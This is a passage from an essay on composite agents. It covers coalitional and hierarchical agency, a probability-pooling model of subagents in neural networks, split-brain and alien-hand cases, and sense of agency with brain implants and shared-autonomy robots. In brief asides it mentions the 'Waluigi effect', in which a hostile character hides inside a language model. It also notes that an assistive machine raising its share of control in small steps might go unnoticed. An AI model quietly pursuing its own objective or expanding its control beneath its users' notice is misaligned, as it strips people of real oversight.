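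A composite of this kind may have no goals of its own. Ngo says that subagents can have beliefs and goals even if the procedure that combines them has none, since it only turns their contributions into a decision. He hopes that more elaborate procedures will let us speak of the whole's beliefs and goals again, with market prices as the beliefs and the results of votes as the goals, but this is still a hypothesis.

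### Whether coalitions last

Critics object that such coalitions are unstable because the subagents could choose a leader at random, and the composite would then maximise that leader's utility. Critics also expect strong selection to turn subagents into parts of a machine with one purpose. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialised organisms, but it works so well as a unit that people mistake it for a single jellyfish.

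Ngo replies that a random leader would miss many deals that could benefit everyone. He concedes that coalitions can collapse, much as democracies can become dictatorships, but he thinks countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. He also thinks coalitions have an advantage as long as agents can't plan for everything. If one subagent comes up with a clever plan, another can warn that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw.

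How much choosing a leader at random wastes depends on what the subagents want. In Ngo's cake example it wastes nothing, because Alice and Bob each expect half the cake and no arrangement could give both of them more. It is wasteful when subagents dislike risk or care about different things. If M cared mostly about hours and P mostly about which job to take, a single leader would decide both, and they would miss the easy trade of letting M set the hours and P choose the job.

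A coalition also needs some way to enforce its agreements. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests, much as Ainslie does, that a self that breaks its predecessors' commitments can expect its successors to break its own. This gives a person's successive selves a reason to keep their word, but it gives M less reason to keep a promise to P, unless M also depends on P's promises.

### Wholes of the same type as their parts

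In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the AI model Claude, Jan Kulveit asks for a theory of how agents combine in which wholes and parts are the same type of mathematical object. He would not accept a cake-cutting rule as such a theory. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract also fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and can't join a larger group as one. A company, by contrast, is made of departments and can belong to a trade association.

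Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels. For example, a company might try to make its employees more loyal, or gain agency by reducing theirs. Ideally, the theory would also define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He contrasts people who suppress some of their motives with people whose different desires "trust the whole". He thinks no existing theory does all this, and compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory.

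To decide whether a group is an agent, Kulveit asks whether the intentional stance is useful for the group as well as for its members. A reader who reviewed the essay suggests a more exact test: a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. By this test, two players can each have goals while the pair has none. Suppose each player can choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss coins. Each player's choice can be intentional, because tossing a coin is the best response to an opponent who would predict any other choice. But the pair's choice can't be intentional, because a pair with a goal could do at least as well by picking the best of the four results directly, so tossing coins is never its single best choice.

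*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter standard for collectives such as groups of cells. Their members must interact, and the collective must also renew the conditions that sustain it, have its own standard of viability, and exercise control beyond what its parts do separately. A hybrid that relied on a company to repair its implant might not qualify.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a model that meets Kulveit's first requirement. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. A composite is another distribution, which they calculate with the same geometric averaging that Dietrich uses for beliefs. For two agents, the probability of outcome *o* is

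p(o) = p₁(o)^β₁ · p₂(o)^β₂ / Z

The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and *Z* rescales the results so that the probabilities also add up to 1. An agent with nonzero weight can in effect veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, because the composite then gives it a probability of zero too.

An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise it on text. The first agent benefits from joining the composite if

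Σ p(o) ln p₁(o) > Σ p₁(o) ln p₁(o)

The left side is its expected welfare under the composite's distribution, and the right side is its expected welfare under its own.

Suppose two agents with equal weights assign probabilities to two outcomes, A and B. One agent gives A a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.4. Before rescaling, A gets √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 and B gets √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346. After rescaling so that the two values sum to 1, the composite gives A a probability of about 0.62.

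| | Probability of A | Welfare alone | Welfare in the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Second agent | 0.4 | −0.67 | −0.76 |

The first agent favours A and the second favours B, and each now gets its favoured outcome less often, so both lose by their own standards. If both had favoured A, the composite's probability of A would have fallen between theirs, so the agent that favoured A more strongly would have lost and the other would have gained. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, no choice of weights can benefit one agent without harming the other.

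With three or more outcomes, both agents can gain. Suppose each gives a probability of 0.899 to a shared favourite, 0.1 to its own second choice and 0.001 to the other's second choice. The composite then gives the shared favourite 0.978 and each second choice 0.011. Both agents' welfare rises from −0.33 to −0.20, because each has nearly vetoed the other's second choice. Ordinary averaging can't make both agents gain, however many outcomes there are. It is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen agent decide, which makes the results more varied.

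Either agent could have raised its welfare to −0.11 without the composite by always choosing the shared favourite, which makes the gain less impressive. An agent's welfare on this measure is highest when its favourite outcome is certain, so its own distribution is rarely the best one by its own standards. The test shows whether an agent does better under the composite than under its own distribution, but not whether it needs the composite to do better.

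### What the pooling model leaves out

The model can't reveal a system's real components. The composite's probability of 0.62 could equally have come from agents that assign 0.9 and 0.23. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be split into any number of different distributions. They add that these components need not match any identifiable mechanism in a trained network.

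An agent can provably gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, which captures part of what Kulveit means by conflict between levels. Some sets of agents can't all benefit under any weights.

The paper applies the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. If training gives more weight to a helpful component but leaves the language model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, either an opposing component must gain weight or other helpful components must lose it to offset the increase.

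Because one distribution represents both beliefs and goals, an agent that expects rain also counts as wanting it. The model therefore can't represent a P that expects M to get its way but wishes M wouldn't. The model's agents also don't bargain or lie, and their weights are fixed in advance.

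## Split brains and alien hands

Cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres, is the closest anyone can come to taking a mind apart to check whether it consists of subagents. Surgeons do this in some people with severe epilepsy when drugs have failed, because seizures then spread less easily between hemispheres. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) report on four recent patients in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. Two stopped having seizures after surgery, and the other two had 98% and 20% fewer.

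After recovering from the operation, people generally say they feel the same as before, and they behave normally around others. The brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what such a large connection was for if people could manage without it. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he began with cats and monkeys. He cut the callosum and the crossing point of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He then trained an animal with one eye covered and tested it with the other eye covered. The animals typically had to learn the task again from scratch.

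### How the classic experiments worked

In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga started testing human patients. Their experiments rely on the fact that the right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at. The left hemisphere handles the right side in the same way and, in most people, also controls speech. The callosum normally passes information between the two.

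A review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), *Split-Brain*, describes a demonstration with a patient called Joe, which went roughly as follows.

1. Joe looks at a point in the middle of a screen.
2. The word "Texas" appears to the left of that point, too briefly for him to move his eyes. It reaches only his right hemisphere.
3. His left hand draws a cowboy hat.
4. Joe comments on the drawing but has no idea why he made it. His left hemisphere, which produces his speech, never received the word.

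Joe drew something associated with Texas instead of copying the letters, so his right hemisphere must have understood the word.

In another experiment, the researchers flashed a digit to the left of the point. Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down for a higher or lower guess until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it. In that case, the pointing helped one person find a word, even though it looked like a game between two players.

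### The interpreter

Many patients do offer an explanation, and it is often wrong. In the best-known case, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. When asked to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. The shovel matched the snowy scene, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen it.

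Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that finds a reason to fit what the person has done. TJ, a patient in the 2025 study, may have given another example. She had to arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern, a task at which the right hemisphere is usually better. With her right hand she couldn't even form a two-by-two square, and after some effort she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and completed five of six patterns. Bekir and colleagues call this anecdotal because TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

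The interpreter limits what we can learn from self-report about who governs. The patient with the shovel wasn't lying, and he was right about why he chose the chicken. He was wrong only about why he chose the shovel, because his left hemisphere had no information about the snow, and nothing in the way he answered showed which explanation was wrong. P's account of a 7-hour day could be wrong in the same way, because P has no more access to M's workings than the patient's left hemisphere had to the snow.

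### Answering with either hand

*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of two split-brain patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Wherever a stimulus appeared, the patients knew it was there and did far better than chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity, whether they answered with either hand or in words. The same held when the analysis covered only the answers they felt sure about. These results contradict the textbook account, in which a split-brain patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in words. However, the patients couldn't tell whether a stimulus on the left matched one on the right.

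De Haan and colleagues report that one patient matched pictures to each other better when they appeared on the left, and matched pictures to words better when they appeared on the right. So his performance depended on which hemisphere received the picture, not on which hand he used or whether he spoke. Pinto and two colleagues call this a "single conscious agent with split perception" in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017). They compare it to one viewer watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

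Gazzaniga and three colleagues replied that two agents could produce the same results. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), their letter, describes three ways this could happen.

- Cross-cueing: one hemisphere can pass hints to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. A patient called LB could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer the larger the digit was. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".
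- Control of the hand on the same side: each hemisphere has some control over both arms. When a patient called JW saw "hot" with his right hemisphere and "dog" with his left, his left hand drew a fire and then drew a dog on top of it. Both hemispheres had evidently guided the same hand, but JW never drew a hot dog.
- Deeper connections: the operation leaves pathways below the callosum intact, and these may carry rough information about where something is.

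Pinto's group objected that cues take time, whereas their patients pointed to a stimulus equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that these patients had had many years to practise. That is plausible, but a cue that is both invisible and instantaneous could explain almost any result. More usefully, they suggest recording eye movements and muscle activity during the tests. They also note that Pinto's group did not publish response times for the experiments with spoken answers, where a delay like LB's would have suggested cueing. The two groups also disagree about the results. Volz and colleagues interpret the data as showing that information about location crossed between the hemispheres but information about identity did not, while Pinto and colleagues report that patients recognised both.

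*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study with one of the same patients, DDC, casts some doubt on using confidence as a sign of conscious perception. DDC was very poor at matching two stimuli on opposite sides but felt very sure of his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine what he had seen on the two sides.

### One centimetre of fibres

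Bekir and colleagues compared a man they call BT with three patients whose callosum had been completely cut. BT's surgeons had left about a centimetre intact at the back, in a part called the splenium, to avoid complications. The splenium connects the brain's visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. They gave all four patients simple bedside tasks, some of which required information to cross between the hemispheres.

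| Task | BT (splenium left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the examiner holds up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not completed |
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the same place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand without seeing it | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

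The three patients with complete cuts did well when the touch and the response involved the same hand (7 of 8, 26 of 26 and 3 of 4 correct), so they could feel the touch and understood the task. When TJ had to name an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although that hand had located every touch. BT had no such trouble with any task. Santander and colleagues (2025) also analysed brain scans of the same group of patients in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, and found that the activity of BT's two hemispheres was about as closely coordinated as in healthy people.

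Bekir and colleagues take the three complete cases as evidence against Pinto's unified agent, but Pinto's patients had far longer to adapt, which makes the comparison less direct. They had their surgery decades before the tests, while these three had theirs between six months and three years before. Time may also have helped BT, who was first tested almost six years after his operation. The numbers are also small. The researchers treat NR's three correct names out of five as no better than chance because there were five objects, but a person who doesn't know which five objects to expect has much less than a one-in-five chance of guessing each name.

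Even so, BT's results suggest that the unity of the whole does not simply depend on the size of the connection. A small remnant did as well as an intact callosum on these tasks. This bears on Musk's plan to merge people with AI by raising bandwidth, since it suggests that the connection may not have to be large. However, BT's hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the surgeons cut most of the fibres between them. The remaining fibres joined two halves of one brain, which is much easier than joining a brain to a machine with a different objective.

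### One agent or two

The case for two agents rests mainly on tasks that split-brain patients do better than other people. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients searched a display for a target about twice as fast when half the display appeared on each side. In another, patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side. Healthy participants gained nothing from the divided display and couldn't remember both sequences. Each hemisphere seems able to work without interfering with the other. Pinto's group replies that healthy people have benefited from divided displays in some other experiments, and nobody thinks healthy people contain two agents.

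In 2008, the philosopher Tim Bayne suggested an intermediate view, in which consciousness switches between the hemispheres and only one of them supports it at any moment. The patient then has one stream of experience, though its contents come from different hemispheres at different times. This would explain why patients who see a face made of two different halves usually respond to one half and don't seem to notice anything odd. The parallel tasks are harder to explain, because Bayne has to say either that the switching is very fast or that one hemisphere remembers its sequence unconsciously.

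The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018) that a split-brain patient has two minds, each with its own experiences and its own ability to act on them, but is one person. This is because neither mind thinks of itself as distinct from the other, and when either thinks about "me", it is thinking about the whole human being. On this view, Joe's left hand drew the hat because one of his minds intended to, but Joe still drew it. This resembles Urban's suggestion that someone with an AI layer would say "I got it", but Schechter, unlike Urban, doesn't infer a single mind from a single "I".

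Bayne, Schechter and Pinto all co-wrote the 2020 review, which concluded that the evidence could not settle the matter. De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct experiment. A researcher would ask the patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, then read each hemisphere's answer from a brain scan. If the hemispheres' choices were unrelated, it would be hard to argue that one agent had made them. Matching choices would be informative only if the patient had no reason to prefer any option, because two agents with the same tastes would also tend to choose alike.

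That experiment would test what the hemispheres choose, whereas most split-brain research tests what information they have. Joe's hemispheres received different words, but both did what the experimenter asked. They also share a body and decades of memories, and a meal satisfies the hunger of both. Patients' everyday behaviour is therefore compatible with either count, just as P and M never clash when no day on offer is longer than 4 hours.

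Researchers may not have much time to find out, because surgeons now rarely perform the complete operation. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) quotes Pinto as saying that the number of patients is falling rapidly. The remaining patients differ in which connections the surgeon cut, how long ago, and how much language their right hemisphere has.

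### Alien hands

Conflict is much easier to see in alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand makes complex movements that the person does not intend. *57-year-old Female with Unusual Left-arm Movements* retells an early case that the German neurologist Kurt Goldstein described in 1908. Goldstein's patient said her left hand had a will of its own. It had tried to choke her, and she had to defend herself with her other arm. An autopsy later found that strokes had damaged her right hemisphere and corpus callosum.

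Neurologists distinguish three main forms by where the brain is damaged. The table describes these forms in right-handed people, and its descriptions of the first two are based on *When the diagnosis is in the patient’s hand* and *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis*.

| Form | Usual site of damage | Hand | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Inner side of the left frontal lobe | Right | Gropes for objects, handles them compulsively and can't let go |
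| Callosal | Corpus callosum | Left | Works against the right hand |
| Posterior | Parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain | Often the left | Feels foreign and may drift upwards |

Only the callosal form of alien hand looks much like a second agent. In this form, one hand undoes what the other has just done, which seems to require a goal of its own. Neurologists call this intermanual conflict, or diagonistic dyspraxia. A hand that grips whatever it touches is closer to what Orseau and colleagues call a device, which follows a fixed rule.

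The forms can also occur together. *Good Prognosis of Mixed Alien Hand Syndrome by Verbal-Cue Rehabilitation Exercise* describes a 57-year-old woman whose right hand couldn't let go of a comb or of the examiner's hand. When she used that hand to comb her hair or eat, her left hand interfered. She was treated with verbal-cue exercises and recovered well despite extensive damage to the callosum. A single case can't show how much the exercises helped, because people often regain some function after brain damage without them. Other patients hold the alien hand down, sit on it, or give it something to grip so that it doesn't grab anything else.

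Such cases are rare, and neurologists don't define the syndrome consistently. According to *Alien Hand Syndrome Secondary to Acute Anterior Corpus Callosum Infarction*, doctors often mistake it for delirium or a seizure. Published reports may therefore overrepresent the most dramatic cases.

### A door with a hand on each side of the argument

The review *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* describes a case simple enough to try the four tests of whose goals govern. A 15-year-old girl had lost most of the direct connections between her hemispheres because her corpus callosum had wasted away. When she tried to open a door, her left hand would close it. Suppose the left hand succeeds on one occasion, and assume for now that whatever part of her brain moves it wants the door closed.

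| Test | Who governs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective test | The girl | The attempt to open the door follows her plan |
| Veto test | Both | Either hand can keep the door closed |
| Explanation test | The left hand's side | The door would have opened if that side had wanted it open, but would have stayed closed if the girl had wanted it closed |
| Conflict test | The left hand's side | The girl wants the door open and it stays closed |

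The left hand has an advantage here partly because the door stays closed unless the girl opens it. Goldstein's patient only had to prevent an action, and one good arm was enough. The girl has to complete one, and if she uses her right hand to hold the left one down, she has no hand free for the door. Giving the left hand something to grip would stop it from interfering while leaving the right hand free.

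The last two verdicts also assume that the left hand's side has a goal. The definition of diagonistic dyspraxia in *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* suggests another explanation, that the left hand does the opposite of whatever the right hand is doing. An examiner could test this by asking the girl to close an open door. If her left hand stayed still or helped, it might be working towards closed doors. If it pulled the door open again, it would have no goal concerning doors. Her wishes would then reliably produce the wrong result in her left hand, much as the father's request did in the son who went swimming. She would be the only component with a goal, and her difficulty would be a faulty hand rather than a rival with its own goal.

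## What users of brain implants report about control

The girl at the door could see that her left hand was working against her. Someone with a brain implant may not be able to tell if the device is doing the same, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, users can't easily observe how a device interprets their brain signals. Users do have a sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action, but as the earlier example of two people with AI layers showed, someone can have this experience without being in control.

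### Predicted and actual feedback

According to the comparator model, an influential theory of this experience, the brain predicts how a movement will look and feel as it sends the command to move. It then compares the prediction with signals from the eyes, skin and muscles. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* that people experience agency when the two match. A noticeable mismatch weakens the experience. If you reach for a cup and your arm swings away from it, you feel that something else moved your arm.

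The comparison starts from the command, so it can't show why the person gave that command or whether a different one would have changed the result. In Barry's terms, it detects success but not decisiveness. If P expects to work 7 hours and does, nothing feels wrong to P, even if M would have kept the day at 7 hours whatever P had chosen.

Researchers often measure the sense of agency by asking people how much control they felt. They can also measure it indirectly through intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the delay. People tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the tone themselves. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, explain that ratings capture a judgement about control, while binding is supposed to capture the feeling of control.

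Binding may partly measure the perception of cause and effect rather than control. In 2012 the psychologist Marc Buehner reported that people also underestimated the delay when a machine pressed the button, which suggests that seeing one event cause another can produce some of the effect. Ratings do concern control, but people can infer an answer from what they see, as Gazzaniga's patient did when he explained the shovel.

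### Becoming oneself with a stimulator

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A standard stimulator is a tool, since it delivers current without pursuing a goal. But the current can affect the user's choices by changing their mood and attitude to risk.

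For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), Sanneke de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people receiving DBS for OCD and asked whether they had changed as a person. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. Some said they had changed completely and others that they hadn't changed at all, but both meant that they were now who they really were without OCD. One woman said that her compulsions used to rule over her and that she was now "a bit in charge again". The researchers selected participants to cover as many kinds of experience as possible, so we can't infer from 13 out of 18 how common it is to feel more oneself.

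A participant known as Adrian changed within minutes of starting stimulation, but noticed only when somebody pointed it out. He lost about 95% of his compulsions, became more outgoing and switched from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believes he has become the person he would have been if he hadn't developed OCD at 13. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but feels that "This is not the man I married". Neither of them can compare him with an adult Adrian who never had OCD.

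Stimulation may also affect the judgement that a user's report depends on. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (a 2015 study) tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Relatives said the patients had become more likely to act without thinking ahead. The patients themselves did not report this change, according to Sanneke de Haan and colleagues, who compare the problem to asking a drunk person whether being drunk is a problem.

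Other users are unsure what to report. In 2016 Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues described a man who had spent seven years using a stimulator for depression. When he said something inappropriate, he couldn't tell whether it came from the device, his depression or himself. By contrast, *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) describes a man who happily called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted he was a person.

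Researchers dispute how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality, and have little evidence. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 works, of which 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and similar texts, 10 were interview studies and only 2 contained quantitative data. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* (2019) argues that lasting changes in people with Parkinson's are more likely to come from the disease than from stimulation, and that doctors can usually correct the effects of stimulation by adjusting the device.

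Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the main limitations of the research. But Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, warn that such trials may not show whether stimulation directly causes personality changes. Patients often have therapy and change their medication at the same time, and recovery alone can transform someone's social life. Patients' expectations matter too. In one trial for severe depression, 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and 2 of 14 responded to sham stimulation.

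*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2023) interviewed six patients and five caregivers both before and after surgery, which makes their accounts easier to interpret. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before their illness, though still far from who they wanted to be.

### A device that only gave warnings

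A device can make someone feel controlled without acting on their brain. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and a handheld unit warned the user when a seizure was likely so they could take medication or move somewhere safe.

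Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence, and a fifth ignored it and carried on as usual. The sixth said it was "always beeping and always red" and made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed. Before the operation she had coped by pretending that her epilepsy didn't exist, and the warnings made this impossible.

The device didn't govern her under any of the four tests. It had no goal and couldn't block anything she decided to do. She couldn't control her epilepsy, and the device kept reminding her of it. Her distress was real, but her report isn't evidence that the implant was making her decisions.

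One of the four who gained confidence went much further, saying of the device that "it became me" and feeling that she could do anything. Gilbert and colleagues consider this a distorted view of her abilities. The device helped her bake and shower safely by warning her of seizures, but it could not prevent them.

### Mobility with mania, or a clear mind in bed

Sometimes a user's preferences depend on whether the device is on. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues describe a 62-year-old man who had started DBS for Parkinson's disease three years earlier. Stimulation enabled him to move but made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but he could no longer leave his bed. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling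 van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert explain that as the disease progressed, the range of acceptable settings between these two states had shrunk to nothing.

The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind if the stimulation was off, or in a psychiatric ward with mania and reasonable mobility if it was on. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose stimulation, and they had him committed to the ward, as he wished.

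The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have felt more authentic when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not on anything the patient said. He may just have found being unable to move unbearable.

The doctors' choice of which state to consult seems right, since he could weigh the options in only one of them. But once he was manic again, he no longer counted as competent to change his mind, so his earlier answer would stand by default. His doctors could deal with this by turning the stimulation down from time to time and asking him again. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) similarly recommends that when a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors try the other device state, allowing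 up to a few hours for the effects to wear off.

Deciding what to do is harder when a patient is competent with the stimulator on and with it off, but chooses differently in each state. In Meier and D'Sa's fictional example, Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a longer operation that might remove the cancer. Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed.

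| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in her usual device state | Her settings may change after the operation |
| Follow her latest choice | It may come from a state she is rarely in |
| Follow her earliest choice | She has had little time to think, and the law lets competent patients change their minds |
| Record her reasons in each state and ask her to consider them in the other | She has no neutral state from which to compare them |
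| Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states | No suitable treatment may exist |

Under the second and third approaches, whoever schedules the consultations can determine the result. Ruth gets the simple operation if her stimulator is on at the last appointment, and the longer one if it's off. This gives her doctors agenda-setting power, even if they don't intend to use it. The fifth approach avoids the problem when it works, although the doctors still decide which treatments to offer. When it doesn't work, the fourth lets Ruth respond in each state to what she said in the other, but it takes considerably more time. Meier and D'Sa don't choose between the approaches, because they think that would require a theory of the authentic self.

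The stimulator has no preference about Ruth's surgery, so her two answers don't come from two components. The explanation test varies only the components' goals, so it would miss the stimulator's effect on her choice. Something can therefore change a person's decision without any other agent's goals governing it.

### When the hand does the opposite

Neuroprostheses, which turn brain signals into movement, allow a more direct test of the sense of agency. In *Did I Do That?* (2013), Pim Haselager points out that when a device corrects errors in noisy brain signals, users may not know whether they or the device caused an action.

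*Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces* (Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2022) reports on a man with a spinal cord injury who had used such a system for two years. A chip with 96 electrodes in his motor cortex picked up which of four hand movements he was attempting, such as opening his hand. Electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles could then produce the movement. The researchers hid his real arm and showed him a virtual one in the same place. In some trials they made the real or virtual hand do the opposite of what he was attempting, and after each trial he said whether he had felt in control.

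When only the virtual hand moved, he reported control in 94% of the trials where it did what he intended and in 5% of those where it did the opposite. When only his real hand moved, the figures were 98% and 9%. The researchers then moved both hands, sometimes in opposite ways.

| Virtual hand, which he saw | Real hand, which he felt | Trials in which he reported control |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | 100% |
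| Opposite | As intended | 69% |
| As intended | Opposite | 52% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 8% |

In the third row, the device made his hand do the opposite of what he intended, yet he reported control about half the time. His injury had left him with little feeling in his hand, although he had learned to recognise the movements from the stimulation. He was also an unusually experienced user, and other people might respond differently.

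Before his hand moved, the activity recorded from his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended. Afterwards, it more closely reflected the movement the stimulation had produced, so the decoder became more likely to detect the opposite of his intention. An implant that read the motor cortex after an action began, to check whether its user had wanted that action, might therefore detect the effects of its own stimulation.

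*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) reanalyses data from this experiment and links the sense of agency to brain rhythms that precede the movement. The same action by the same device may therefore feel more under the user's control on some occasions than on others.

Users may also tolerate feedback that doesn't match their brain activity if it helps them. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that people generally felt less in control when the feedback differed from their decoded brain activity, except when it corrected an action they were controlling badly.

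### Sharing the work with a machine

The brain-interface copilots described earlier improved performance, but better performance can come with a weaker sense of agency. Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards an object. A computer blended each person's command with its own, using the weight α from the earlier formula for shared autonomy. As the computer's weight rose, the arm took a more direct path and participants felt less in control. Across trials, the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52.

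The computer steered the arm toward the object that participants had been asked to grasp. The arm also moved only while they pushed the joystick, so they could stop it even with α at 1. They lost control over the path but not the goal, and their ratings alone couldn't show which kind of control they had lost.

Participants could then choose the computer's weight with a dial. They kept it at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials and near 1 in about 20%, and steered without help in only 5%. However, the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of trials participants did not change it while the arm was moving, so many may have just accepted the default.

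Most of them also failed to notice when the weight given to the computer differed by 0.1 between two trials, though most could detect a difference of 0.2. A machine that increased its share in small steps might therefore take over much of the work before its user noticed.

Collier and colleagues suggest monitoring the sense of agency by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. If a user pushes forward and the computer pulls equally hard to the left, the arm moves at 45 degrees to the command. A large angle would be a useful sign of conflict, but a small one could mean either that the user and the computer agreed or that the computer had influenced the command.

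The participants came from a general research pool, and people with disabilities may experience assistance differently. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied steering an assistive robot themselves than using it fully automated, although automation took much less effort.

Better performance doesn't always weaken the sense of agency. *Variable task difficulty with augmented sensory feedback for motor training* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger intentional binding went with better performance. This may be because people who do well through their own skill have more control and so feel more of it, whereas in Collier's experiment the computer produced the improvement.

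People can also take credit for a machine's contribution. Collier and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which participants attributed an improvement to themselves even though they knew they had help. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which a device stimulated people's muscles to make them push sooner. When the timing was adjusted to each person, participants reacted faster and still felt that the action was theirs.

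According to *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026), which draws on such research, people feel in control when a system's actions are well timed, predictable and aligned with their own. M could meet all these conditions while pursuing its own objective, as long as P didn't intend anything different.

### How much a report of control is worth

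An observer can find out how reliable a user's reports are by making the device depart from the user's intention in some trials, with prior consent, and recording which departures the user notices. The experiment by Serino and colleagues provides the necessary numbers. Suppose the man's real hand is equally likely to do what he intends or the opposite. If he can feel the movement and sees nothing that contradicts it, a report of control raises the probability that his hand obeyed him from 50% to

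0.975 / (0.975 + 0.088) ≈ 92%

If the virtual hand always does the opposite of the real one, the same report raises it to only

0.689 / (0.689 + 0.522) ≈ 57%

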